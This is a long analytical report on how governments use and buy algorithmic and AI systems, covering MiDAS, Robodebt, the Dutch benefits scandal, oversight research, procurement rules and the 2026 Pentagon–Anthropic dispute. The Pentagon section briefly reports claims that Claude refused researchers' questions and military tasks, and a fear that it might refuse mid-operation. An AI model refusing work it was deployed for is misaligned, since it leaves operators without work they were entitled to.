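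A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. Others were reversed for lack of evidence. The well-known 93 per cent error rate came from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the computer's cases.

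The agency had received warnings from several sources. A lawyer who headed its policy group testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, though the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the record is unclear about which director he told. A consulting firm had suggested that the computer only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. Judges ruling on alleged misrepresentation upheld the agency 8 per cent of the time, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

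Little of this seems to have reached the director, who could stop the system. She received updates on MiDAS every week or two and testified that she knew of no serious issues with it. The head of the overpayment collection unit, whose staff took calls from claimants, had no power to halt collections. Her staff told callers who questioned the fraud finding itself to hang up and ring customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between the two phone lines. That policy probably kept many complaints from reaching the collection unit.

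Around August 2015, staff told the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she had its automatic decisions switched off. A month later the US Department of Labor warned her that a computer may not make such decisions. She disputed this, and the department formally found a breach of federal rules in November. Michigan moved her to another job in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported, and began refunding more than $20.8 million that year. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted her and the policy head immunity from the claims of four remaining plaintiffs, because no clearly established law had forbidden the notices and procedures used in their cases. The court did not decide whether those notices were constitutional (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

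MiDAS mostly followed its rules, so more software engineers would not have fixed it. The agency controlled those rules, so lack of access was not the problem either. There may also have been a technical fault. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records pointed to trouble moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe, but officials would neither confirm nor deny it.

### Robodebt and the warning on file

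In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for reversing fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robodebt, also hand-coded, made the same mistake by spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights. It examined payments to almost 900,000 people for the years 2010 to 2013 alone, according to King's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (2023).

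Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In November 2014, before the scheme existed, Social Services received written legal advice that averaging income "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

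By the end of 2016 the public was complaining loudly, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the scheme to improve it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official intentionally misled that inquiry. The royal commission had already found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice, falsely said it concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have exposed this. The Ombudsman's staff could have understood those instructions if they had been shown them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four people referred to it, and judged that it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by the two it had found against.

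Appeals also revealed the problem. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal that heard them, ruled against averaging. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department could cite 114 decisions that had accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that those had not considered the relevant law. Officials needed someone to read the reasoning in the decisions, because a count of wins and losses would not have shown this.

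The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that this did not comply with the law. It later cancelled those debts and repaid the money it had collected on them. In a passage quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*, the royal commission said the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. If so, the scheme ran for nearly three years after officials should have seen what was wrong.

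### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch childcare-benefit case involved machine learning, but the algorithm was only part of the problem. For years the tax administration accused parents of fraud over small errors, such as a missing signature, and made them repay a full year's benefit. It wronged tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. From 2013 a model trained on earlier applications scored new ones for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and found this unlawful and discriminatory.

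The model selected parents for checks, but people and the law determined what happened next. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents into a system that reclaimed everything over a trivial mistake. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this harsh practice until October 2019.

As in Australia, the tax administration already had a written warning. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensating them that August. Most of the parents got nothing until journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had forced the matter into the open. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Parliament could compel officials to testify and could force out the ministers responsible,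 which a caseworker or an internal lawyer could not do.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Governments often respond to such failures by requiring a person to approve what the computer proposes. Michigan reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that staff had handled and 85 per cent of those they had not. That gap may not show the effect of human review, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff may also have applied the same logic trees as the computer, in which case they added no independent judgement. The consultants' proposal for human review also had a flaw, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it.

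Dutch officials reviewed the applications that their model scored as risky. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why an application had a high risk score, so they could not tell whether the reason was a doubtful document or the applicant's nationality.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that better-designed review would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared the assumptions behind them with research on how people use automated advice. People in those studies judged the advice poorly, often following bad advice and overruling good advice. Green argues that the policies therefore give agencies an excuse to use faulty systems and leave the blame with the caseworker. He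 would require agencies to show, before deploying a system, that it suits the task and that their staff can oversee it.

Later experiments complicate the usual explanation, automation bias, which is a tendency to trust machines too readily. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands the same advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. People may give in to advice in general, whatever its source. Agencies would still have reason to worry, because a computer can advise on every case and repeat the same mistake each time.

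*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and newer experiment on whether reviewers notice unfairness. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI advice, and they followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. The participants were bankers and human-resources staff, not officials deciding real claims, but officials usually have less time for each case than an experiment allows.

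An agency can measure deference without knowing what causes it. In the sampling example, about 7,500 of the 10,000 flags are wrong, so good caseworkers would clear roughly three-quarters of the flags. If they clear only 20 per cent, at least 5,500 honest households still face an accusation. The agency could also add 100 flagged claims that it knows to be honest to the caseload, without telling the caseworkers, and count how many they clear. Both checks need results from many files, so a reviewer who sees only one file at a time cannot make them.

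### An audit by outsiders

An agency may not want to look closely at its own AI systems, so someone outside it should be able to. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, published a framework of requirements for algorithms. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the security and management of the computer systems, and it includes ethical questions in every area. The court then applied it to nine algorithms in use, some simple and some complex, and published the results as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

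Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had failings ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to a risk of bias or unauthorised access to data. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs. An outside supplier developed and ran it, and the office and the supplier had not properly agreed who was responsible for what. The office could not check for itself whether the judgements were right or, for example, whether the algorithm rejected more photographs of people with dark skin.

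The Court could do this work because the law entitles it to see what ministries hold, and some of its auditors could interpret that material. But it cannot order a ministry to switch off an algorithm. It reports to parliament, which has to press the ministry to act. Its audit also mainly examined whether agencies had their systems under control, and an agency with good documentation can still make many wrong decisions. An auditor would have to recheck individual cases to count those errors.

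Nine algorithms is also a small number compared with the 433 AI systems the Court counted in its 2024 survey of 70 central government bodies. Only about 5 per cent of those systems appeared in the country's public register of algorithms.

### What a public register leaves out

A register is supposed to let anyone see which systems a government uses. Canada published its first register covering the whole federal government in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They examined what each entry disclosed about the algorithm, the procedures around it and the judgement left to staff.

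The entries give a fair picture of what the government is building and buying. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, and only a small share serve the public directly. Some 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent in production. Agencies had built 43 per cent themselves and bought 38 per cent from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. The register is less complete on whether systems use citizens' personal data. About 21 per cent of the systems do, but 24 per cent of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

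The register's entries contain much less about how the systems work in practice. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure. Many describe a system that classifies or summarises documents without mentioning that it can be wrong. A border agency tool called Fuzzy Search ranks possible matches and helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry includes almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, such as whether they may ignore it or must search the traveller's luggage.

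Some systems may be missing from the register. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used in processing visas and study permits, isn't listed by name, though Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another name. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies have no entry. Some may use no AI, but the register doesn't show which ones those are and which failed to report it.

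The researchers read the register entries but did not visit the agencies, so an entry that omits training does not show that staff received none. They sorted the descriptions by judgement and discussion, without calculating how often independent readers would have agreed. They argue more broadly that the register makes AI look like a set of reliable tools and hides the decisions that people might want to contest. That is plausible, but confirming it would take evidence about how officials and citizens read the register.

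Better technical descriptions alone would not fill the gap. An entry for Robodebt could have stated, accurately, that the system compared tax records with people's reported income to find overpayments. To see the danger, a reader would also have needed to know that the system averaged a year's income over fortnights, and how many people had successfully disputed their debts. An agency that already rechecks a random sample of its cases could add the error rate to its entry at almost no cost.

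## What agencies learn by buying AI

An agency that rechecks its own cases finds a system's mistakes only after the system has begun to make them. It can learn earlier, while it is buying the system, because a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to answer questions and the agency can still decline to buy. Many governments buy most of their AI. US Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). Scholars expect the share to be higher in states and cities, which are less likely to employ people who can build AI.

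How much an agency learns depends on whether it is an informed buyer, meaning one that can specify what it needs, test what vendors offer and refuse what falls short. Specifying mostly takes domain knowledge, while testing takes technical expertise and access to the product. Refusing takes authority and an alternative, which may be another vendor, a system built in-house or no AI at all.

### From stating the need to renewal

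Before the hypothetical benefits agency buys its fraud-detection system, officials write down what they need. If they first look through a few hundred overpayments, they may find that most came from late wage reports, which a reminder letter would prevent more cheaply than any software. Caseworkers could also tell them this. But an official who works from a vendor's brochure or an old tender will probably just ask for "an AI fraud-detection system" without considering a letter.

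During market research, the agency can call other agencies that use a product and ask how many flags turned out to be wrong and how quickly the vendor fixed faults. This is probably the easiest information to get in the process. Its reliability depends on the other agencies' records, though, and an agency that never rechecked a sample has no error rate to share.

An agency learns which conditions vendors will accept when it issues a tender, the formal invitation to compete for the contract. It could ask every bidder for separate error rates for people with steady and seasonal earnings, and could learn something from a bidder's failure to provide the second figure. Agencies often don't ask such questions, out of habit. Johnson and colleagues point out that cities buy AI under rules that also cover pencils and school buses, which don't require questions about training data. Bidders' written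 answers should cover the source of their data, their test results and the conditions in which the system does badly. Vendors often leave out these details, partly because they fear that competitors will read them.

An agency can learn more from a trial than from any written answer. Suppose it withholds from the vendor 300 old files in which investigators proved fraud and 1,000 in which they confirmed that the claim was honest. The vendor has advertised that its system catches 90 per cent of fraud and flags 5 per cent of honest claims. In the trial, the system flags 240 of the 300 frauds, or 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 75 to 85. It also flags 80 of the 1,000 honest claims, or 8 per cent. Among 100,000 claims with 1,000 frauds, that would mean 800 correct flags and 7,920 wrong ones, so about 9 per cent of flags would be right, instead of the 15 per cent that the vendor's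 figures imply. Even this result may overstate the system's accuracy, because the 300 files contain only the kinds of fraud that investigators already knew how to find. Many buyers never run such a trial, perhaps because they have no engineer to do it or because they settle for a demonstration on data that the vendor chose.

An agency can get written promises most easily before it signs the contract, while the vendor still needs its signature. Lawyers who treat the system as a finished product may forget to ask what happens when the vendor changes it.

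By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the agency may know more about the system's mistakes than the vendor does, which helps it judge whether to renew. But switching has become expensive, because the agency has trained its staff on the product and stored its files in the vendor's format. If moving to an equally good rival would cost $2 million, the current vendor can charge up to $400,000 a year more than the rival over a five-year contract before switching would save the agency money.

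### Policy choices inside a product

The legal scholars Mulligan and Bamberger argue that AI systems bought from vendors effectively "make policy", as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disclosure or Marketing?* A system's designers decide what it predicts, which data it learns from and which errors it avoids, and these decisions involve value judgements. Officials remain accountable for the results, though they may not know that anyone made a choice. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore see greater transparency as a necessary first step towards letting governments examine these choices and take part in them.

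The threshold in a fraud-detection system is a good example. Suppose the vendor's default setting catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and flags 4,950 of 99,000 honest households, while a stricter setting catches 700 frauds and flags 990 honest households. Choosing the default means wrongly flagging 3,960 more households to catch 200 more frauds. A legislature could debate that trade-off at length, but if the agency never asks about the setting, a product manager at the vendor will have made the choice.

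Only some design choices matter in this way, and the agency could ask the vendor to change the threshold. Governments can also make bad choices themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency supplied the rules for MiDAS, and those rules treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. The argument is strongest for choices that change who gets accused or paid and that no official knew about, because officials cannot defend or correct a choice they do not know about.

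### What vendors disclose

In 2018, the legal scholars Brauneis and Goodman published an early test of what agencies knew about their algorithms, using open-records requests to 42 US agencies. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the agencies consistently had no access to basic information about the systems they were using, such as what data a system had learned from or which facts about a person it used. Records requests suit this question because an agency cannot hand over documents it never received. But a missing document does not show whether the vendor refused to supply it or the agency never asked.

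Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments, and compared their answers with the cities' handbooks and contract templates. All seven cities were using AI they had bought, and five could not develop their own. The employees said that vendors knew things the cities did not, that the cities had little leverage to demand more, and that it was unclear who should monitor a system after the purchase. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and most of the cities were large. Smaller places, with fewer specialists, probably find these problems harder to handle.

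The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments formed in 2023, created the AI FactSheet to try to close the knowledge gap between agencies and vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how a system works, what data it uses and how well it performs, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

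Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not specify what the images showed. Another ten named the type of data but rarely said where it came from. For instance, a tool for reviewing building permits was trained on old project files, but the vendor did not name the municipalities that supplied them.

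The answers on performance had about as little detail. Twenty-one forms contained no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. (The study also gives 22 as the number of forms with the lowest evaluation score.) Some vendors gave a figure without enough information to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Others answered with a selling point, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time taken to write reports. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same material.

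The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors understandably saw the form as a chance to advertise, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also worried that competitors would obtain their methods through public-records laws. Some did not know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model and had never seen its training data. An agency with the right to inspect everything such a vendor holds will still learn nothing about that data.

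Some officials did not want the details. One said they cared only about how the product would solve the problem, not about the programming. Others wanted to know about training data, but interviewees on both sides doubted that agencies could always interpret a detailed answer. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a dialogue but cannot serve as an assessment. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone, and suggest independent audits and trials as well. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could then ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system.

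The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so even a full form would need checking. The evidence for the dialogue comes mostly from interviews with people in or around the coalition, and the researchers worked closely with the coalition. Nobody has compared agencies that followed up on the answers with those that did not. The forms are also voluntary and mostly public, and vendors may disclose more in a confidential negotiation with a contract at stake.

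### Terms worth having in a contract

Four contract terms do most to keep an agency informed after it has signed:

- **Testing rights** let the agency, or an expert it chooses, run its own cases through the system at any time, not only before the purchase.
- **Logs** record what went into the system, what came out, which version was running and what the caseworker did next. Without them, the agency may be unable to explain a decision to a tribunal a year later.
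- **Notice of updates** tells the agency when its old error rate may no longer apply. It is most useful with enough time to repeat the tests and a right to delay the change.
- **Exit terms** oblige the vendor to return the agency's data in a usable format and keep the old system running during a move. They reduce the $2 million cost of leaving, and so also the price that the vendor can charge for staying.

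These terms provide access and some authority, but somebody still has to run the tests and read the logs.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum issued in April 2025 and known as M-25-22, instructs US federal agencies to assemble a team for each AI purchase with the relevant expertise, such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and law. Agencies must judge early, as far as practicable, whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. Their contracts must spell out who owns what, and must permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also address lock-in, which is being unable to leave a vendor at reasonable cost, and make sure they keep whatever they need to operate and monitor the system.

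Vought is less strict about evidence. He says agencies should seek tests in realistic conditions "where practicable", and encourages them to obtain documentation they can use to track performance. An agency with no engineers might reasonably decide that a realistic test is not practicable, even though it needs one most. The rules apply to tenders issued from the end of September 2025 and to renewals after that date. They do not cover the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

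A second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, covers large language models, the AI behind chatbots. It implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report outputs that violate either principle, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. They may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests or for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers. Where practicable, they should avoid requiring the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

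Agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. That gives them real authority over a narrow matter. But the developer usually writes the acceptable use policy and the summary document for all its customers, so an agency that asks only for the minimum may learn little that it could not have read for free. None of the four documents has to include the error rate on the agency's own work. Vought also acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate, the same difficulty the FactSheet vendors described.

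Hickok (2026), in the legal publication *Lawfare*, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum's text supports both objections, since it does not require independent tests and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting officers mandatory instructions in May. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

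### Buying without a tender

All these safeguards work only if somebody notices the purchase. Johnson and colleagues found that many cities run their full checks only on contracts above a certain price, which lets employees acquire free or cheap AI without them. Yet a free trial of an AI note-taker can expose as many confidential conversations as a paid licence. When the trial ends, staff may depend on the tool, which would make it harder for the agency to refuse the vendor's terms.

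AI can also arrive in software that the agency already owns. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that contain AI if they are widely available to the public and have substantial other purposes. A word processor that suggests spellings is exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI probably is not. The exemption saves officials from running a full AI review for every spellchecker. But a vendor can later add a feature that summarises case files, and the word processor will still meet both conditions.

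M-26-04 partly covers this gap by requiring agencies to ask about language models inside other software they are buying. When a vendor adds features to a language model already under contract, agencies need only consider requiring updated disclosures.

Staff sometimes use AI tools that their agency has not bought. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies about AI in British local government, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs. Several said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and pasting in confidential case notes. One put the council traffic to ChatGPT at over a thousand users a month. Some of that use may have been harmless, but a council without a contract for the tool has no promise about its data and no logs, so it cannot find out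 what staff typed.

### A market with few suppliers

Agencies can refuse a bad product more easily when a better one exists, but participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues complained that British councils have few alternatives. Microsoft has won over £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier. Microsoft also sells a lot of ordinary software, so this figure reflects dependence on the company better than it reflects its share of the AI market.

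Councils also rely on a handful of firms that make specialist software for local government. One participant said that these firms want to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. Another described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors", because they can send feedback but cannot count on a prompt response. These are the buyers' complaints, and the vendors might answer that they cannot rewrite a product for each council. Still, the second participant's council apparently knew what it wanted changed but lacked the power to insist on it, and more training would not give it that power.

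A single council's weakness may be due to its being a small customer. But in 2026 a supplier also refused the terms of the US Department of Defense, which is among the largest customers in the world.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems created "a significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from the later appeals court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses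 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Department officials do not want a supplier to forbid an operation that Congress and the courts allow. The department also worried about reliability, fearing that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

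Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, repeated the charge on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The two prohibitions in the court's account are narrower.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to impose it. The company also argued that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, and that the government's reading of the law would give him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

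The courts disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington majority accepted that the department had broken procedure but called the error harmless. It also held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

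Part of the Washington case concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates. The court also cited Claude's refusals of military tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved them. A department with good testers could have measured how often Claude refused, and a contract could have given it control over updates. Neither would have settled whether the department may use a product for a purpose that its maker forbids, a question on which the two sides already understood each other.

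The department depended on Claude for a time. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reported, citing CNBC. But it had other possible suppliers, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It has since told reporters that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Although Anthropic could refuse its terms, the department could switch suppliers with months of work, which a British council with only one suitable supplier cannot do.

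The designation goes further than a refusal to buy, because it also lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The California ruling leaves the department free to stop using Claude and choose another provider, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. An informed buyer needs that freedom, but not the power to label a firm a security risk for declining a contract term. The government would answer that a contractor's systems, like its own, can fail in an operation. The Washington ruling could affect other American suppliers whose limits conflict with what the government wants, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A firm that fears the label may drop its limits, or it may choose not to sell to the department, leaving it with fewer suppliers.

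On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the department will not have to buy Claude again.

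## Governments as sources of AI

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense paid for much of the AI research in the United States. When it later needed a replacement for Claude, the models it tested came from other private companies. Governments still supply AI by funding research, providing data, lending time on public supercomputers and employing staff who build systems. What they learn depends on which of these they do. Staff who train a model learn what tends to go wrong, which is hard to learn from awarding grants and hearing what researchers hope to achieve.

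### From funder to customer

In the early 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA) began to fund AI laboratories at American universities. Its programme managers could withdraw that funding. They also read proposals long before anyone published results, heard about failed projects, and could compare rival laboratories.

Machine translation was the first branch of the field to lose its funding in this way. Three American agencies had asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the work they were funding. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators. Federal funding for the subject then largely stopped for a decade. The committee included specialists in language and computing, but its main findings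 needed little technical expertise, since non-specialists could compare the quality and cost of the translations.

Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, known for his work on fluid dynamics, to review AI research. He concluded in 1973 that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason he gave was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities as problems get larger. A program that must choose among 10 options at each of 10 steps faces 10 billion possible sequences, so a method that solves a toy problem may be hopeless on a real one. AI researchers protested, some of them in a televised debate, but public support shrank to a few universities. Lighthill was right about the obstacle but less well placed to judge how long it would last, because that depended on methods nobody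 had invented yet.

DARPA continued to evaluate AI for decades. In 2004 it held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished that year, but five did the next. Because the agency had set the course and watched every vehicle, it knew how well the technology worked. Google later hired several of the leading competitors to develop self-driving cars, and from then on officials learned about the technology mostly from what the company told them or was legally required to report.

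Governments have also supplied data that private firms gained the expertise to use. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers taught a computer to translate by giving it the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. This data was essential to reviving machine translation, the field that ALPAC had helped to shut down.

As companies came to spend far more on AI than public research budgets could, governments increasingly became their customers. A government that no longer funds the leading work stops hearing about failed experiments and unpublished progress. It also cannot end a project by withholding a grant, and refusing to buy the product may have little effect on the company.

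### What American agencies build themselves

Governments have continued to build AI for their own use. Daniel Ho, who told the Senate in 2023 that government cannot govern AI without understanding it, had earlier helped to run a survey of AI in the US government. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) started with about 300 federal bodies and excluded military and intelligence bodies and any with fewer than 400 employees. In 2019 the researchers searched public documents from the remaining 142 for machine learning in the agencies' core work. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, but only a third of the uses were fully deployed.

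Agency staff had built 84 of the 157 systems, or 53 per cent. This surprised the researchers, because most of the literature on government algorithms was about procurement. The computer scientists on the team also rated the systems' technical sophistication, from simple statistical models at the bottom to deep learning, which uses large neural networks, at the top. Only 12 per cent of all the systems clearly reached the top level, but 61 per cent had too little public documentation to rate. Among those that could be rated, the share was 31 per cent. A simple model may suit the job and be easier to explain to a court, so a low rating is not necessarily a criticism.

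*AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a shorter brief on the survey, says that "innovative, public-spirited technologists" inside agencies created many of the most compelling tools. This is the researchers' judgement, and the count of 84 systems does not establish it.

The balance looked similar in 2024. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), writing as the federal chief information officer, reported that agencies had developed about half of that year's reported uses in-house. The 2025 inventory is harder to interpret. Slightly more than 1,600 entries include details of who developed the system. Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63 per cent of these, leaving 37 per cent developed by agency staff alone.

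The figures of 53 and 37 per cent are not comparable, so they do not establish that the in-house share fell. The 2020 survey classed each system by its main developer, while Brookings grouped mixed projects with contracted ones. Most of the 2025 entries also lack information about who developed the system. The in-house share of the whole inventory could be anywhere from about 16 per cent to about 72 per cent, depending on how many of the systems in those entries agencies built alone.

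A comparison within the 2025 inventory is more reliable. Among projects not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting are roughly even, but contractors had a part in 72 per cent of deployed systems. Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may have become better at building, so their newer projects rely more on their own staff, or they may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to turn it into a working service. In the second case, agency engineers would learn little about maintaining a system over the years after launch, when many of the faults appear.

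The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had ten uses of AI in the 2020 survey, more than all but one other agency. More than 7,000 companies file financial reports with it, some hundreds of pages long, so SEC staff developed a dashboard of about 200 measures to help them decide which companies to investigate. One part is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It is trained on old filings and predicts misconduct from signs such as corrected earnings and past enforcement cases. Staff then examine the companies it flags. SEC employees told Engstrom and colleagues that the tool helped them use their time better, but a comparison of the number of frauds they found with and without it would be stronger evidence.

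The SEC's experience would also be useful when it buys a system. Its investigators wanted to know why a model had picked a company, because a risk score alone gave them nothing to investigate. Its past cases, like a benefits agency's old files, were an imperfect record of fraud. An official who has struggled with both problems will probably ask a vendor about them. But a random forest is much simpler than a large language model, and the SEC would learn little from it about how a chatbot might mislead an investor.

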